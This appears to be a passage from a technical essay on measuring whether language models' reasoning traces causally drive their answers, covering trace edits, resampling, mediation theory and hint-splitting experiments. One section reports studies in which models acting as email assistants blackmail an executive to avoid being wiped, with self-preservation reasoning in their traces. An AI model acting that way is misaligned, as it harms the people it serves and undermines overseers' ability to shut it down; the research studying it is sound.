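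Truncation also complicates the paper's main claim, that traces have a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through, after which steps contribute little. The horizon is the step, excluding the first, that does the most damage when corrupted. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, it was step 16 of 16, so there were no later steps that could be superfluous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity, since a low score can mean either that the model relies little on a step or that the steps before it were already enough.

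### Edits whose correct consequence is known

When a mistake in free-form reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, it is hard to tell whether the model ignored the trace or the mistake didn't matter. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer, so each edit to that text has exactly one correct result.

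They used four tasks:

- **RiceChem:** the model fills in a true-or-false checklist about a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- **AVeriTeC:** the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- **TabFact:** the model writes a query that checks a statement against a table, and the result of the query is the verdict.
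- **CRUXEval:** the model lists the values of variables as a short Python function runs, and then gives the function's output.

Each model first produced intermediate text and an answer. The experimenters then edited the text, correcting it if it was wrong and otherwise introducing an error that implied a different answer. They put the edited text where the model's own output would go and had the model supply only the answer. In one RiceChem case, Qwen-3 8B had marked seven items true and given a grade of 7. After the experimenters changed one item to false, the model gave a 6, as the grading rule required.

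The study covered twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, all set to output the most likely token at every step. The table shows how often, on average, the answer matched the intermediate text.

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RiceChem** | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| **AVeriTeC** | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| **TabFact** | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| **CRUXEval** | 46% | 30% | 23% |

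Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns and conclude that intermediate texts are influential context but not stable causes of the answer. The last column requires two successes and the first only one, so the gap can't be negative and exaggerates the problem. On TabFact, the gap still counts against the models even though they followed the edited query more often than their own. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and shows that the edit made little difference on RiceChem but a substantial one on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval.

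The strongest evidence that a model bypassed its trace comes from Qwen3-235B, the largest model, on CRUXEval. Its answers matched its own list of values 74% of the time, but the edited list only 17% of the time. For the smallest Qwen model, both rates were 26%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at code work out the output from the function itself. A trace can therefore agree with the answer in most ordinary runs and still have little effect on it.

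In another experiment, the models passed the intermediate text to a program that applied the rule. The gap mostly fell below three percentage points, and Somov and colleagues infer that many earlier failures came from difficulty in applying the rule. But with the program, the model only has to copy the text, and the program guarantees that the answer follows from it. This is a good way to build a system whose answers depend on a checklist, though it is weaker evidence about whether the model would have used the checklist without the program.

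Telling the models to trust the edited text had mixed results. Under the most forceful instructions, the share of AVeriTeC cases in which the answers matched both times rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B but fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen-3 8B. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its share on RiceChem from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same kind of training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share almost unchanged, at 29%.

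The models also followed inserted errors more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues interpret this as a difference between disrupting an answer and repairing one. It could also be because corrections went only to problems the model had already gotten wrong, which were probably harder.

### Text the model would never write

Suppose a model writes in its trace that x = 3 and y = x + 1 = 4, and an experimenter changes the 4 to a 7. A model that ignores the 7 may not be using its trace at all, or it may have read the trace, noticed the error and corrected it. The test would classify both models as unfaithful, although the second depends on its trace in the ordinary sense. More generally, a hand-edited trace may be text the model would never produce, so the model's reaction to it may reveal little about its normal runs.

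Ye and colleagues tried to limit the problem by filtering their edits. They let an edit change the text's length by at most two tokens. They also capped the corrupted text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, at 1.5 times the original's for mathematics and 3.5 times for the other tasks. This removes the strangest edits, but a sentence can look plausible and still be one the model wouldn't write at that point.

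Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters by inserting sentences with similar meanings from different sources. In their main scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. They compared these with what they call on-policy sentences, which they got by having the model continue its own trace many times from the chosen point and keeping continuations with the intended meaning.

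Sentences inserted from elsewhere had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, showed the same pattern. The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence were not there after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%).

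So a hand edit that doesn't change the answer is weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. The handwritten sentences may have had weaker effects than resampled ones partly because they were generic ("Actually, I'm not sure about this"), while a resampled sentence could respond to the particular idea before it ("However, that's speculative"). Likelihood alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because sentences that an AI agent constructed with access to the model's token probabilities also had weaker effects than resampled ones.

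The pattern doesn't hold on mathematics problems, where the models ignored 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. Hand edits may therefore be less misleading for arithmetic, the subject of many early tests, than for decisions.

Hand edits can also be defended without claiming that they are realistic. A doctor who is going to correct a model's diagnostic checklist needs to know the controlled effect of that edit, which is what the model does with the corrected checklist, however unlikely it was to write one. Resampling can't always measure this effect, because an experimenter may draw thousands of continuations without getting the corrected checklist.

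### Resampling a step

Resampling can also measure the importance of a sentence the model has already written. Macar and colleagues keep everything before the sentence, sample 100 new continuations from the model, and select those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They compare the distribution of final outcomes in these continuations with the distribution that follows the original sentence. This is an interventional effect in which the replacement sentence is drawn at random from the model's own distribution, given the prompt and the trace so far.

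If an experimenter removes a sentence such as "my survival comes first", the model may express the same idea three sentences later, and the removal will seem to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They also measure importance using only the continuations in which the idea never reappears.

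Macar and colleagues applied this to 20 blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The models' stated wish to survive therefore seems to have done little to cause the blackmail, although they caution that examining the models' internal computations might lead to a different conclusion.

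Keeping only continuations in which an idea never returns can distort the comparison, because it selects on text written after the intervention. A run may avoid the idea because it has already turned towards another outcome. This is a reason for caution about the larger values, such as those for planning. Distortion is a less likely explanation for the values near zero in four different models, because it would have to cancel a real effect in each one.

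Correlations in ordinary traces cannot replace this experiment. When Qwen3-8B screened résumés, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Macar and colleagues also used regression to estimate that the sentences in a trace mediated 77.5% of the effect of a candidate's apparent race and gender. That estimate involved no resampling, so part of it may come from sentences that correlated with the decision without causing it.

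### When a pooled effect has no individual effect behind it

Miles raises a problem for interventional effects that applies even when every trace is realistic. He proposes that any measure of mediation should at least meet the sharp null criterion, which requires the measure to be zero if no individual has a mediated effect. Natural indirect effects always meet this criterion, but interventional indirect effects can violate it because a random draw may give one individual a mediator value that only other individuals would ever have.

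Take two equally large groups of prompts, and suppose for simplicity that each prompt always leads to the same trace.

| | Trace without the hint | Trace with the hint | Hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Even-handed | Slanted | Never |
| **Group B** | Even-handed | Even-handed | Only after a slanted trace |

The hint changes the trace only in group A, and the answer depends on the trace only in group B. The hint therefore does not affect the answer through the trace on any prompt.

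Now suppose a researcher sorts the traces into two pools, one written with the hint and one without it. Half of the traces in the first pool are slanted, and none in the second are. The researcher keeps the hint in every prompt and gives each prompt a kind of trace, slanted or not, drawn at random from one of the two pools.

| Probability of the hinted answer | Draw from the hinted pool | Draw from the plain pool |
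|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0 | 0 |
| **Group B** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **All prompts** | 0.25 | 0 |

The pooled indirect effect is 0.25, although every individual effect is 0. If group A makes up a share p of the prompts, the pooled effect is p(1 − p), which is largest when the groups are the same size. Miles's counterexamples also approach 0.25.

Classifying traces and averaging each link separately can lead to the same mistake as pasting a trace about one question after a different question, which few researchers would do. In this example, the hint makes a trace slanted on half of the prompts, and a slanted trace changes the answer on half of the prompts, so multiplying the two averages gives 0.25 again. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that hints work *through* traces just because, on average, hints slant traces and slanted traces change answers.

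Drawing the traces within each prompt removes the problem. In group B, the model then receives only even-handed traces, with or without the hint, and in group A it ignores whatever trace it receives. The effect is therefore 0 for every prompt and on average. This works because the researcher can add or remove the hint while holding the question fixed. When the model samples its tokens, the same procedure gives the average natural effect for each prompt, which satisfies Miles's criterion.

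VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of example in 2017 and replied that it would be extremely unusual for the people whose mediator responds to the treatment to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. A complete separation seems unlikely for language models too, but a partial one is easy to imagine. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers followed the trace in word problems but hardly at all in addition, so a benchmark that mixed the two would contain something like both groups.

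Miles proves that the pooled effect can still have the wrong sign even when there is some overlap between the groups. Suppose that on 45% of prompts the hint turns a slanted trace into an even-handed one, but the trace doesn't affect the answer. On another 45% the trace is always even-handed, but the answer would follow a slanted one. On the remaining 10% the hint makes the trace slanted and the answer follows it. The true average effect is +0.10, and no prompt has a negative effect. But the hint lowers the share of slanted traces from 45% to 10%, and the answer follows the trace on 55% of prompts, so the pooled effect is 0.55 × (0.10 − 0.45) ≈ −0.19.

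Pooled effects can still be useful under Miles's argument, because they correctly predict what would happen if someone actually redrew the mediator from a pool. In research on health disparities, for instance, they can estimate how much a gap between two groups would shrink if one group had the other's distribution of some risk factor. But such a prediction is not evidence about mechanism.

For a single step of a trace, fixing the prompt may not be enough. The two groups could be two kinds of opening that the model writes on the same prompt, where the later step responds to the hint after one opening and influences the answer only after the other. If the hint also affects which opening the model writes, the opening is a recanting witness, and Miles shows that two natural repairs fail. The first draws the step from runs with the same opening, which can produce an effect of almost 0.5 in either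 direction when no individual effect exists. The second draws the step according to the opening that the same run would have had under the other prompt. This satisfies the criterion, but only because the result equals the natural effect, which again depends on how the two runs are coupled.

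## Separable effects: showing the hint to one stage only

Natural and interventional effects both involve changing the mediator. A third approach leaves the mediator alone and splits the cause into parts that each act along one path. An experimenter can then apply one part without the others in an ordinary, single-world experiment. Robins and Richardson proposed the idea in 2010, and Robins and colleagues developed it into what they call an interventionist theory of mediation. Many researchers call these effects separable effects.

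The main example adapts an argument that Pearl made in favour of natural effects. In an invented trial, all the smokers who receive help to quit do so, and all the others keep smoking. Researchers record who develops high blood pressure and later who has a heart attack. Nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale in a year, and the researchers want to predict how many heart attacks there would be if every smoker switched to them, compared with if every smoker quit.

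Let A be smoking, M be high blood pressure, and Y be a heart attack. Robins and colleagues split A into nicotine (N) and everything else in the cigarette (O).

```
     ┌──► N (nicotine) ────────► M (blood pressure) ───┐
A ───┤                                                 ▼
     └──► O (everything else) ───────────────────────► Y (heart attack)
```

In the trial N and O always go together, because smokers get both and quitters get neither. A nicotine-free cigarette separates them by setting N to 0 and O to 1. The graph has no arrow from N straight to Y and none from O to M. The researchers are assuming that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke doesn't affect blood pressure. If they are right, a smoker who switches has a quitter's blood pressure and a smoker's exposure to everything else:

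Y(n=0, o=1) = Y(a=1, M(a=0))

The right-hand side is the cross-world counterfactual that statisticians object to, in which the same person both smokes and doesn't. The left-hand side is what happens to someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes.

### Predicting an arm that nobody has run

A full trial of N and O would have four arms: ordinary cigarettes, nicotine-free cigarettes, nicotine alone, and neither. The trial of quitting has only the first and last arms. Robins and colleagues prove that researchers can use these arms to predict the results of the nicotine-free arm if two conditions hold.

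1. Switchers and quitters have high blood pressure equally often:

 P(M(n=0, o=1) = m) = P(M(n=0, o=0) = m)

2. Among people with the same blood pressure, switchers and ordinary smokers have heart attacks equally often:

 P(Y(n=0, o=1) = y | M(n=0, o=1) = m) = P(Y(n=1, o=1) = y | M(n=1, o=1) = m)

The proof is short. The rate of heart attacks among switchers is an average over blood pressure, whatever the conditions:

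P(Y(n=0, o=1) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(n=0, o=1) = y | M(n=0, o=1) = m) P(M(n=0, o=1) = m)

Condition 2 replaces the first factor with the rate among ordinary smokers, and condition 1 replaces the second with the share among quitters. The result is

Σ_m P(Y = y | A=1, M=m) P(M=m | A=0)

which is the mediation formula again, this time without cross-world independence. With invented numbers, the prediction works as follows.

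| | Have high blood pressure | Heart attacks, high pressure | Heart attacks, normal pressure | Heart attacks, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smokers** | 40% | 10% | 4% | 6.4% |
| **Quitters** | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
| **Switchers (predicted)** | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5.2% |

Quitting lowers the rate by 3.8 percentage points, and switching would lower it by 1.2.

Researchers can't test either condition with the existing data, since both refer to an arm that nobody has run. They can run it once the new cigarettes are on sale. If tar also raises blood pressure, more than 20% of switchers will have high blood pressure and condition 1 will fail. If nicotine also damages the heart in some other way, condition 2 will fail.

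Condition 2 can also fail because of an unmeasured common cause of high blood pressure and heart attacks. Nicotine gives high blood pressure to some people who would not otherwise have it. Smokers with high blood pressure are therefore a different mix of people from switchers with high blood pressure, and may have a different underlying risk of heart attack.

This second condition fails in the river-blindness studies. An analyst who opened the clinic to people who had already chosen whether to buy ivermectin would learn both that the mediation formula was wrong and what the clinic's true effect was.

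*Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) makes the same point about studies of how long patients go before some event. When the conditions fail, the effects are still well defined, as long as it is clear what applying each component means. The only consequence is that researchers have to run the mixed arm instead of predicting its result.

The conditions are also weaker than they look. They concern rates in groups, so they allow nicotine to act directly on some people's hearts as long as the effects cancel out. They also don't require anyone to say what would happen if a doctor set a patient's blood pressure to a chosen value. But the conditions alone don't make the result a natural effect. For Y(n=0, o=1) to equal Y(a=1, M(a=0)), nicotine must have no direct effect on any individual's heart, and the rest of the smoke must have no effect on any individual's blood pressure.

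### One value for each arrow

An ordinary intervention gives a variable one value, and everything downstream responds to it. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines an edge intervention, which gives the variable a separate value for each arrow leaving it. Setting A to 0 on the arrow to M and to 1 on the arrow to Y produces Y(1, M(0)). The nicotine-free cigarette is one way to carry out such an intervention.

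They advise using edge interventions only where one can at least imagine assigning just the part of the treatment that matters for a particular arrow. This advice is hard to follow in some proposed uses. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) considers HIV drugs, which can fail because the chemistry doesn't work or because patients skip doses. A doctor might want to choose the drug with the best chemical effect, with adherence held at some reference level. Physically splitting this treatment would require a pill that acted on the virus like one drug and affected patients' willingness to take it like another.

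Suppose a prompt affects an early step L of a trace, a later step M and the answer. The prompt then has three outgoing arrows, and including or omitting the hint separately on each gives eight arms. One is the three-step procedure discussed earlier, in which the model writes L with the hint, M without it and the answer with it again. Robins and colleagues describe an eight-arm trial of this kind for a treatment with three components.

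This doesn't recover the natural effect through M alone, because that effect involves L both with and without the hint, and each arm has only one L.

### The hint trial

A hint can be split in this way according to the stage at which the model sees it. Let R be 1 if the hint is in the prompt while the model writes its trace, and S be 1 if the hint is in the prompt while the model writes its answer. In an ordinary run R and S are equal, just as nicotine and the rest of the smoke go together in an ordinary cigarette. An experimenter can separate them by taking a trace written with the hint and placing it after the prompt without the hint, or the reverse, before the model writes its answer.

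In the running example, the table's four cells are the four arms.

| Hint shown to | Prompt during reasoning | Prompt during answer | Probability of hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither stage** | x | x | 0.10 |
| **Reasoning stage only** | x' | x | 0.55 |
| **Answer stage only** | x | x' | 0.40 |
| **Both stages** | x' | x' | 0.90 |

Condition 1 now requires that S not affect the trace. This holds because the model finishes the trace before the answer stage begins. Condition 2 now requires that, given the same words and the same prompt at the answer stage, the answer not depend on which prompt produced the words. This holds if the software recomputes the model's internal states from the text, but may fail if it keeps the states from when the model wrote the trace.

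Condition 2 is this secure only for the exact words of a trace on a single question. If a researcher records only whether each trace is slanted, slanted traces from the hinted prompt might contain stronger arguments for the hinted option than slanted traces from the plain prompt, and the model might follow them more often. Traces with the same label would then lead to different answers depending on R. Pooling questions of different difficulty can cause the same failure.

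When the trace is treated as exact words, however, predicting the mixed arms' results from ordinary runs is impractical. Blood pressure was either high or normal, so the researchers could look up how often smokers with each reading had heart attacks. But a trace of several hundred words from the plain prompt may never appear in the hinted runs, even if there are many, so there would be no data on how the model answers after that trace with the hint present. The experimenter therefore has to run the mixed arms, which takes little more compute than running the ordinary ones.

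Robins and colleagues mention a further check, for the possibility that a treatment may contain something that belongs to neither component, so that applying both components separately would not reproduce it. The check adds the two original treatments to the four arms, for six in all. For a hint, this is the transplant check described earlier, in which the experimenter puts traces back after the prompt that produced them.

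The effects follow by subtraction, and they equal the pure and total natural effects calculated earlier. For example, showing the hint to only the answer stage of a plain run adds 0.30, which is the pure direct effect. The numbers must match because a model that sees the hint only at the answer stage writes C(x) and then answers given x' and C(x), so its answer is Y(x', C(x)).

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation study therefore also works as a three-arm trial, and its results do not depend on claims about what any single run would have done. The models answered immediately after the trace, so the boundary between the two stages was clear.

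### Why define the same number differently

The separable version adds something even for a model that can be rerun, although the choice of definition might look like a matter of taste if the numbers are the same. Robins and colleagues partly present the choice that way, comparing cross-world counterfactuals to Wittgenstein's ladder, which one can kick away after climbing it.

A separable effect corresponds to an action someone could take. A developer worried that users' opinions sway a model could filter them out before the model reasons, or leave them in for the reasoning and remove them before the answer. In the running example, the first change would lower the hinted answer's rate from 0.90 to 0.40, and the second would lower it to 0.55. The awkward choice between a "pure" and a "total" effect also becomes a practical one, since it depends on whether the other stage will still see the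 hint.

The separable version also requires researchers to specify less about the trace, because the model writes every trace in the trial itself, in response to one of two prompts that differ only by the hint. Researchers don't have to say what a particular run would have written under another prompt, as with natural effects, or choose the trace's text, as with controlled effects. Andrews and Didelez give the difficulty of intervening on a mediator as one motive for such alternatives.

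Finally, an experiment can show that a claim about separable effects is wrong. For example, the claim might be that the model will give the hinted answer 40% of the time if the hint is hidden during reasoning. A developer who builds a filter to hide the hint might find that the rate is 60%, perhaps because the filter leaves traces of the hint behind, and would then know that the forecast was wrong for that system. The claim that a particular run would have given the same answer without the hint can't be tested this way, because it depends on a coupling that no experiment on the model's output can settle.

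Andrews and Didelez warn that this testability comes from redefining direct and indirect effects, so the results need careful interpretation. The four-arm trial measures the effect of showing the hint at a given stage. We can interpret this as an effect that passes through the words of the trace only if the two conditions hold.

A mixed arm can also give the model inconsistent input. If the trace contains "the professor suggests B" but the prompt no longer mentions a professor, the mismatch may lead the model to rely less on the reasoning. This is a real consequence of hiding the hint, but it may not be what the experimenter wanted to study. One response is to analyze only traces that don't mention the hint.

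*Conditional separable effects* (2020) gives a fair way to do this. Among people who have not had some event after treatment, it compares two arms of a four-arm trial that differ only in the treatment component that acts on the outcome. For a hint, the experimenter would have the model write all traces with the hint present, keep those that never mention it, and draw answers with and without the hint. The comparison is fair because the answer stage can't change whether a finished trace mentions the hint.

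The same selection would not give a fair estimate of the reasoning stage's effect. Traces from the plain prompt never mention the hint, so the experimenter would be comparing all of them with only the hinted traces that don't mention it. If the model tends to mention the hint on questions it finds hard, the hinted group would contain fewer hard questions.

### Moving the boundary through a medical trace

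An experimenter could also remove the hint partway through the reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) uses this design to compare two kinds of misleading cue. The first comes from MedMisBench, a benchmark that pairs each medical question with an invented clinical claim supporting a wrong option, such as a false description of which duct drains a segment of the liver. The second, which Linzmayer and Elhadad added for each question, names the same wrong option without any argument, such as "The correct answer is D."

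Across 8,627 questions, the bare answer misled all three models more often than the invented evidence did. The table shows the share of replies that gave the wrong option the cue supported.

| | No cue | Invented evidence | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

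To find where in the reasoning the influence built up, they adapted Macar and colleagues' transplant method. They used 40 DeepSeek traces, 20 for each kind of cue. Every trace ended in the cue's answer without mentioning the cue, and came from a question on which the cue had raised that answer's rate by more than 20 points. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence, placed each resulting opening after the question without the cue, and had the model continue it 30 times. This took 28,870 continuations.

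Each cut is an arm that shows the model the cue up to a certain sentence and hides it afterwards. Neither stage is shown the cue if nothing is transplanted, and only the reasoning stage is shown it if the whole trace is transplanted. If every sentence counts as a stage, a trace of 77 sentences, the median length in this study, has 2⁷⁷ possible patterns of showing and hiding the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad's design samples only those that start with the cue and drop it once.

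The two kinds of cue gave different curves.

| | Invented evidence | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Point in the trace where the cue's answer first reached 50%** | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| **Average probability of the cue's answer along the trace** | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The figures are medians over the 20 traces, where 0 is the start of a trace and 1 is its end. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that invented evidence shapes the reasoning early, while a bare answer influences it closer to the conclusion. This is plausible, since the model can reason from a false clinical fact at once but not from an answer letter.

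They also argue that any rise must come from the transplanted text, because the new prompt contains no cue. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that the cue put the misleading content into the text, because they chose traces that had ended in the cue's answer, and some traces written without a cue would also have ended in that answer.

In the running example, suppose an experimenter collects traces from the *plain* prompt and keeps only those that led to the hinted answer. Eleven in twelve of them would be slanted. If the experimenter placed them back after the plain prompt, the model would give the hinted answer about 50% of the time, compared with 10% for plain traces in general and 55% for hinted ones. Selection alone would produce almost the whole rise from 10% to 55%, without any hint.

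The hint acts through the trace by making slanted traces more common, so an experiment that selects slanted traces can't measure this effect. Macar and colleagues' curves have the same limitation, because the team hand-picked one trace per question from those that had ended in the hinted answer. To estimate the separable effect, an experimenter would transplant a random sample of all the traces written with the hint, do the same with traces written without it, and subtract the second result from the first.

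Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matched traces from clean runs, and that the late rise for bare answers might reflect when the model usually commits to an answer. The contrast between the two kinds of cue is more robust, because they selected both groups by the same rules. But traces that adopt the answer the invented evidence supports without repeating the evidence are rarer, so those 20 may be less typical of their kind.

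In a second test, they used 40 traces in which the model had silently resisted the cue. They placed the openings of these traces after the question, with the cue still present, and the probability of the cue's answer fell. It reached 50% sooner with invented evidence than with a bare answer (medians of 0.29 and 0.55, p = 0.046). After the complete trace, the median probability was 0.03 with invented evidence and 0.28 with a bare answer.

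That 0.28 might reflect a direct effect, in which the bare answer still influences the model's final answer after its reasoning has reached a different one. But the cue is present at both stages in this test, so there is no mixed arm. Placing the same 20 traces after the question without the cue would show how much of the 0.28 is due to the cue at the answer stage and how much to weak or unfinished reasoning.

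The main experiment also shows that the size of an effect "through the trace" depends on where the trace ends. After each cut, the model continues reasoning without the cue and may correct itself. With the boundary halfway through, most of the evidence traces would already have reached 50%, but most of the bare-answer traces would not. With the boundary at the end, the bare answer's late influence would also count as an effect through the trace. Experimenters who report a separable effect therefore have to state exactly when they removed the hint.

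### Do the components exist?

One objection to separable effects is that a treatment may not have separate components. Anyone can write down two copies of A and call them N and O. Robins and colleagues note that such copies fit the graph perfectly in the existing data because they never differ, and that this fit proves nothing. N and O are meaningful only if somebody knows what it would be to set one without the other.

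*Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) relaxes this requirement. The two components can be new treatments that researchers assign in place of the original, rather than physical parts of it. The effects of these new treatments are still meaningful, but researchers need further assumptions to explain how the original treatment works from them.

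The split by stage meets the stricter requirement when an experimenter controls the prompt at both stages, because an ordinary hinted run consists of showing the hint at the reasoning stage and again at the answer stage. It may not meet the requirement when someone outside the company tests a closed model. The tester could ask for the reasoning in one request, then paste it into a second request, with or without the hint, and ask for an answer. Those are new treatments in the relaxed sense. The results describe a system of two requests, and they are evidence about the model's usual replies only if the model treats its own pasted reasoning like reasoning it has just written.

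### Splitting the hint by its content

A treatment may also have too many components. Robins and colleagues add a variable L to the smoking example. Smoking affects L, which affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Either nicotine alone affects L, the rest of the smoke alone does, or both do. The first two theories predict different rates of heart attacks for nicotine-free cigarettes. Under the third, data from the original trial aren't enough to predict the rate. A four-arm trial could help decide between these theories.

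They also show that the two predictions need not conflict if we divide the cigarette further, into nicotine, tar and the remainder. If tar is what affects L, one formula correctly gives the effect of removing nicotine alone, and the other correctly gives the effect of removing nicotine and tar together.

Hints have the same problem. Suppose a hint names option B and gives an argument for it. An experimenter could split the hint by content, into the argument and the bare letter, instead of by stage. One might assume that the argument works through the reasoning and the letter works directly on the answer, like nicotine and the rest of the smoke. Under that assumption, the mediation formula predicts what the letter alone would do. The traces would be like those from the plain prompt, the answers after each kind of trace would be like those from the full hint, and the hinted answer would have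 a probability of 0.40.

Now suppose that the experimenter runs this arm and finds that the letter alone makes 60% of traces slanted, instead of one in six. If the answers after each kind of trace are as predicted, the hinted answer's probability is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66

Condition 1 fails because the letter also changes the reasoning. The letter's effect is 0.56, while the effect of showing the whole hint to the answer stage is 0.30. Calling both "the direct effect of the hint" would make the results seem contradictory.

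The failure in this example is realistic. Macar and colleagues' hint was only a professor's opinion that a certain option was right, with no argument, and it still changed how the model reasoned. So a bare letter doesn't act on the answer alone. Splitting the hint by content can still help someone decide which sentences to filter out of a prompt, but it doesn't separate the effect through the trace from the rest of the hint's effect.

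Splitting a hint by content takes four arms. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested three of them (no cue, the evidence alone and the answer alone) but never showed a model both cues together. Their figures for the DeepSeek model still imply that the two effects can't simply add up. The model chose the wrong option 12.0% of the time with no cue. The evidence raised that rate by 50.8 percentage points and the bare answer raised it by 61.4, so adding both effects would give 124.2%. Any division of the combined effect between the two cues would therefore have to account for a large negative interaction.

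The source of a cue could be a third component. A bare answer attributed to an authority, such as a clinical guideline, raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points. The rise was 53 points when the cue had no stated source and only 4 when it attributed the same kind of assertion to the patient. The benchmark gives each question a single source, so part of the difference may be due to the questions. Testing every question with all three versions of the cue would isolate the effect of the source, and showing each version to one stage only would reveal whether the model discounts the patient's opinion while it reasons or when it answers.

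## Words or internal states: where the path is cut inside the model

Hiding a hint from the answer stage isolates the effect of the trace's words only if the software recomputes the model's internal states from the text without the hint. Ordinarily, the software keeps the states it computed while the model wrote the trace, and those states depend on the prompt. A hint can therefore influence the answer without changing a word of the trace, even if the model doesn't attend to the hint when it answers.

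### What the model stores at each position

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for every token, called a key and a value, and the software stores them in a cache. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) describes how the model uses this cache to generate text: it computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with the keys of all the tokens before it. Each comparison gives a score A_ij, for current position i and earlier position j, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

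α_ij = exp(A_ij) / Σₖ exp(A_ik)

The model then averages the values using these weights and passes the result on. This mechanism, called attention, is the only way information moves from one position to another.

The trace states are the keys and values at the trace's positions. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. In later layers, they also depend on information from earlier text. If a trace contains the words "option B", the states stored for "B" in these layers will differ depending on whether the prompt contained a hint.

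A hint in the prompt can thus affect the answer in three ways:

- **Word route:** the hint changes which words the model writes in its trace.
- **State route:** the hint changes the states stored for the trace, even if the words are the same.
- **Direct route:** the model attends to the prompt while writing its answer.

The route through the words also passes through stored states, because the model can read its own words only through their keys and values. The two routes differ in what the hint has changed.

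The direct route includes more than the hint's own tokens. If the hint comes before the question, as in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the states stored for the question also reflect the hint.

### Eight arms

Each route can be supplied with either the plain prompt or the hinted prompt, which gives eight combinations. Let x_W be the prompt that produces the words, x_T the prompt used to compute the trace states, and x_D the prompt the model attends to while answering. If s(x, c) stands for the trace states when text c follows prompt x, the probability of the hinted answer in any arm is

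Σ_c p(c | x_W) p(h | x_D, s(x_T, c))

The prompt and the words together determine the internal states, so the average in each arm doesn't depend on how an experimenter couples the random numbers of different runs.

The table extends the running example. Four of the probabilities are the ones used throughout, and the other four are new and equally invented.

| Words from | Trace states from | Answer attends to | How to run it | Hinted answer |
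|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Plain | Ordinary run | 0.10 |
| Hinted | Plain | Plain | Text transplant | 0.55 |
| Hinted | Hinted | Plain | Transplant with cached states | 0.70 |
| Hinted | Hinted | Hinted | Ordinary run | 0.90 |
| Plain | Hinted | Hinted | Text transplant | 0.40 |
| Plain | Plain | Hinted | Transplant with cached states | 0.25 |
| Plain | Hinted | Plain | States from a separate pass | 0.20 |
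| Hinted | Plain | Hinted | States from a separate pass | 0.75 |

A text transplant moves only the words. The software recomputes the trace states from the new prompt, so the states and the direct route always receive the same prompt. A transplant with cached states moves both the words and their states. In the last two arms, the experimenter has to run the words after the other prompt, save the states at the trace's positions, and insert them into a run whose words and prompt are of the opposite kind.

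Combining states from two runs is easiest when the prompts have equally many tokens, because the trace then occupies the same positions in both runs. An experimenter could arrange this by replacing the hint with a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens.

### Direct or indirect?

The first four rows of the table change one route at a time. The words add 0.45, the states 0.15 and direct attention 0.20, for a total of 0.80. The indirect effect is 0.45 (56% of the total) if the state route counts as direct, and 0.60 (75%) if it counts as indirect.

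Wang and colleagues count any information about the prompt that remains in the trace states as indirect, because by their definition it has passed through the trace. This definition suits someone who wants to know whether the model got its answer by using the computation it did while reasoning or by going back to the question.

Including the internal states in the mediator works less well for someone who relies on reading the trace, because two runs can have identical words and different states. An influence on the states alone bypasses everything that reader can see. Counting that influence as direct also fits the notation Y(x, c), where c is a text that anyone could have written. If the mediator includes the states, an experimenter can no longer write it by hand.

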